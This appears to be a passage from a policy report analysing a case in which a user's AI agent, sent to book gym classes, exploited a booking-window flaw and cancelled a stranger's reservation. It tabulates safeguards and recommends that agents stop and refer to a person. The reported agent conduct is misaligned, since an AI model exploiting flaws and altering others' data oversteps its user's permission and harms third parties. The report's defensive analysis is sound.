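Finally, users need a readable record of what their agents do. Bird learned of the removal only because the agent told him. The Directorate recommends logging agents' use of tools in readable form and preventing agents from altering the logs.

### The Melbourne steps

The table applies these safeguards to the case as Bird reported it, on the assumption that the agent did book classes beyond the limit.

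| Safeguard | Early booking | Removal of the other member |
|---|---|---|
| Server checks the date | Prevented | No effect |
| Server checks who owns the reservation | No effect | Prevented |
| Logs and alerts | Repair only | Repair only |
| Reversible cancellations | No effect | Repair only |
| Model trained to refuse or ask | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented |
| Separate software blocks cancellations | No effect | Prevented |
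| Agent confined to the booking page | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| User approves acts that affect others | Probably no effect, because it looks like an ordinary booking | Prevented, if Bird read the prompt and refused |
| Agent stops at the first flaw | Prevented, if it stopped before booking | Prevented |

The safeguard in the last row requires no knowledge of the gym's code and no list of permissions. By most accounts, the agent had already found a way past the booking window when it tried the cancellation. If it had stopped when it found that first flaw, the stranger would have kept their place.

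### After an agent finds a flaw

The Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. One such case is when an agent gets a booking it had reason to think impossible. The agent may be wrong to suspect a flaw, because some gyms let members on expensive plans book early, but then the user only has to answer one question. Bird's agent told him about the first flaw but did not stop.

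The user should give back whatever the agent gained and report the flaw to the company that makes the software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advisory tells organisations to report flaws to the company immediately, and to contact CISA, the US cyber security agency, if the company does not respond. A gym member who doesn't know who makes the software can ask the gym to pass the report on. The report should include when the agent acted, which account it used and which bookings changed, so that the company can repair the damage. The report should stay private until the company has fixed the flaw.

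Bird had the agent draft the report and approved it himself. This is sensible because an agent that emailed such reports unasked could reveal a flaw to the wrong people or accuse a company of one that doesn't exist. Requests to approve a flaw report are also rare enough that the user will probably read them.

The advisory encourages software makers to set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which gives outsiders a way to report flaws. The programme's policy usually sets out which systems people may test and how. Typical rules forbid changing other people's data and require the finder to stop as soon as the flaw is clear. Many companies also promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules.

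These policies suit researchers who read the rules before they start testing. Bird had not planned to test anything, and his agent changed another customer's record before he knew there was a flaw to report. Under a strict reading, the policies would not protect him. Each policy also binds only the company that issues it, so a software maker's policy would not stop the gym from closing his account, a prosecutor from bringing a charge or the displaced member from suing.

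The US Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. It does not cover an agent sent to book a class, because the agent has another purpose. The user probably did not intend the first incident, so he needs protection less for that than for a second visit to confirm the flaw. He should report what has already happened and let the company reproduce the flaw.

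Contract terms may do more than criminal law to discourage a customer from reporting a flaw his agent exploited, because if the site bans automated tools, he has to admit breaking its terms. A platform could remove that deterrent by promising not to punish a customer who stops at once, returns what the agent obtained and reports the flaw promptly. The platform would lose very little by making this promise, and the customer's report might be the only warning it gets.
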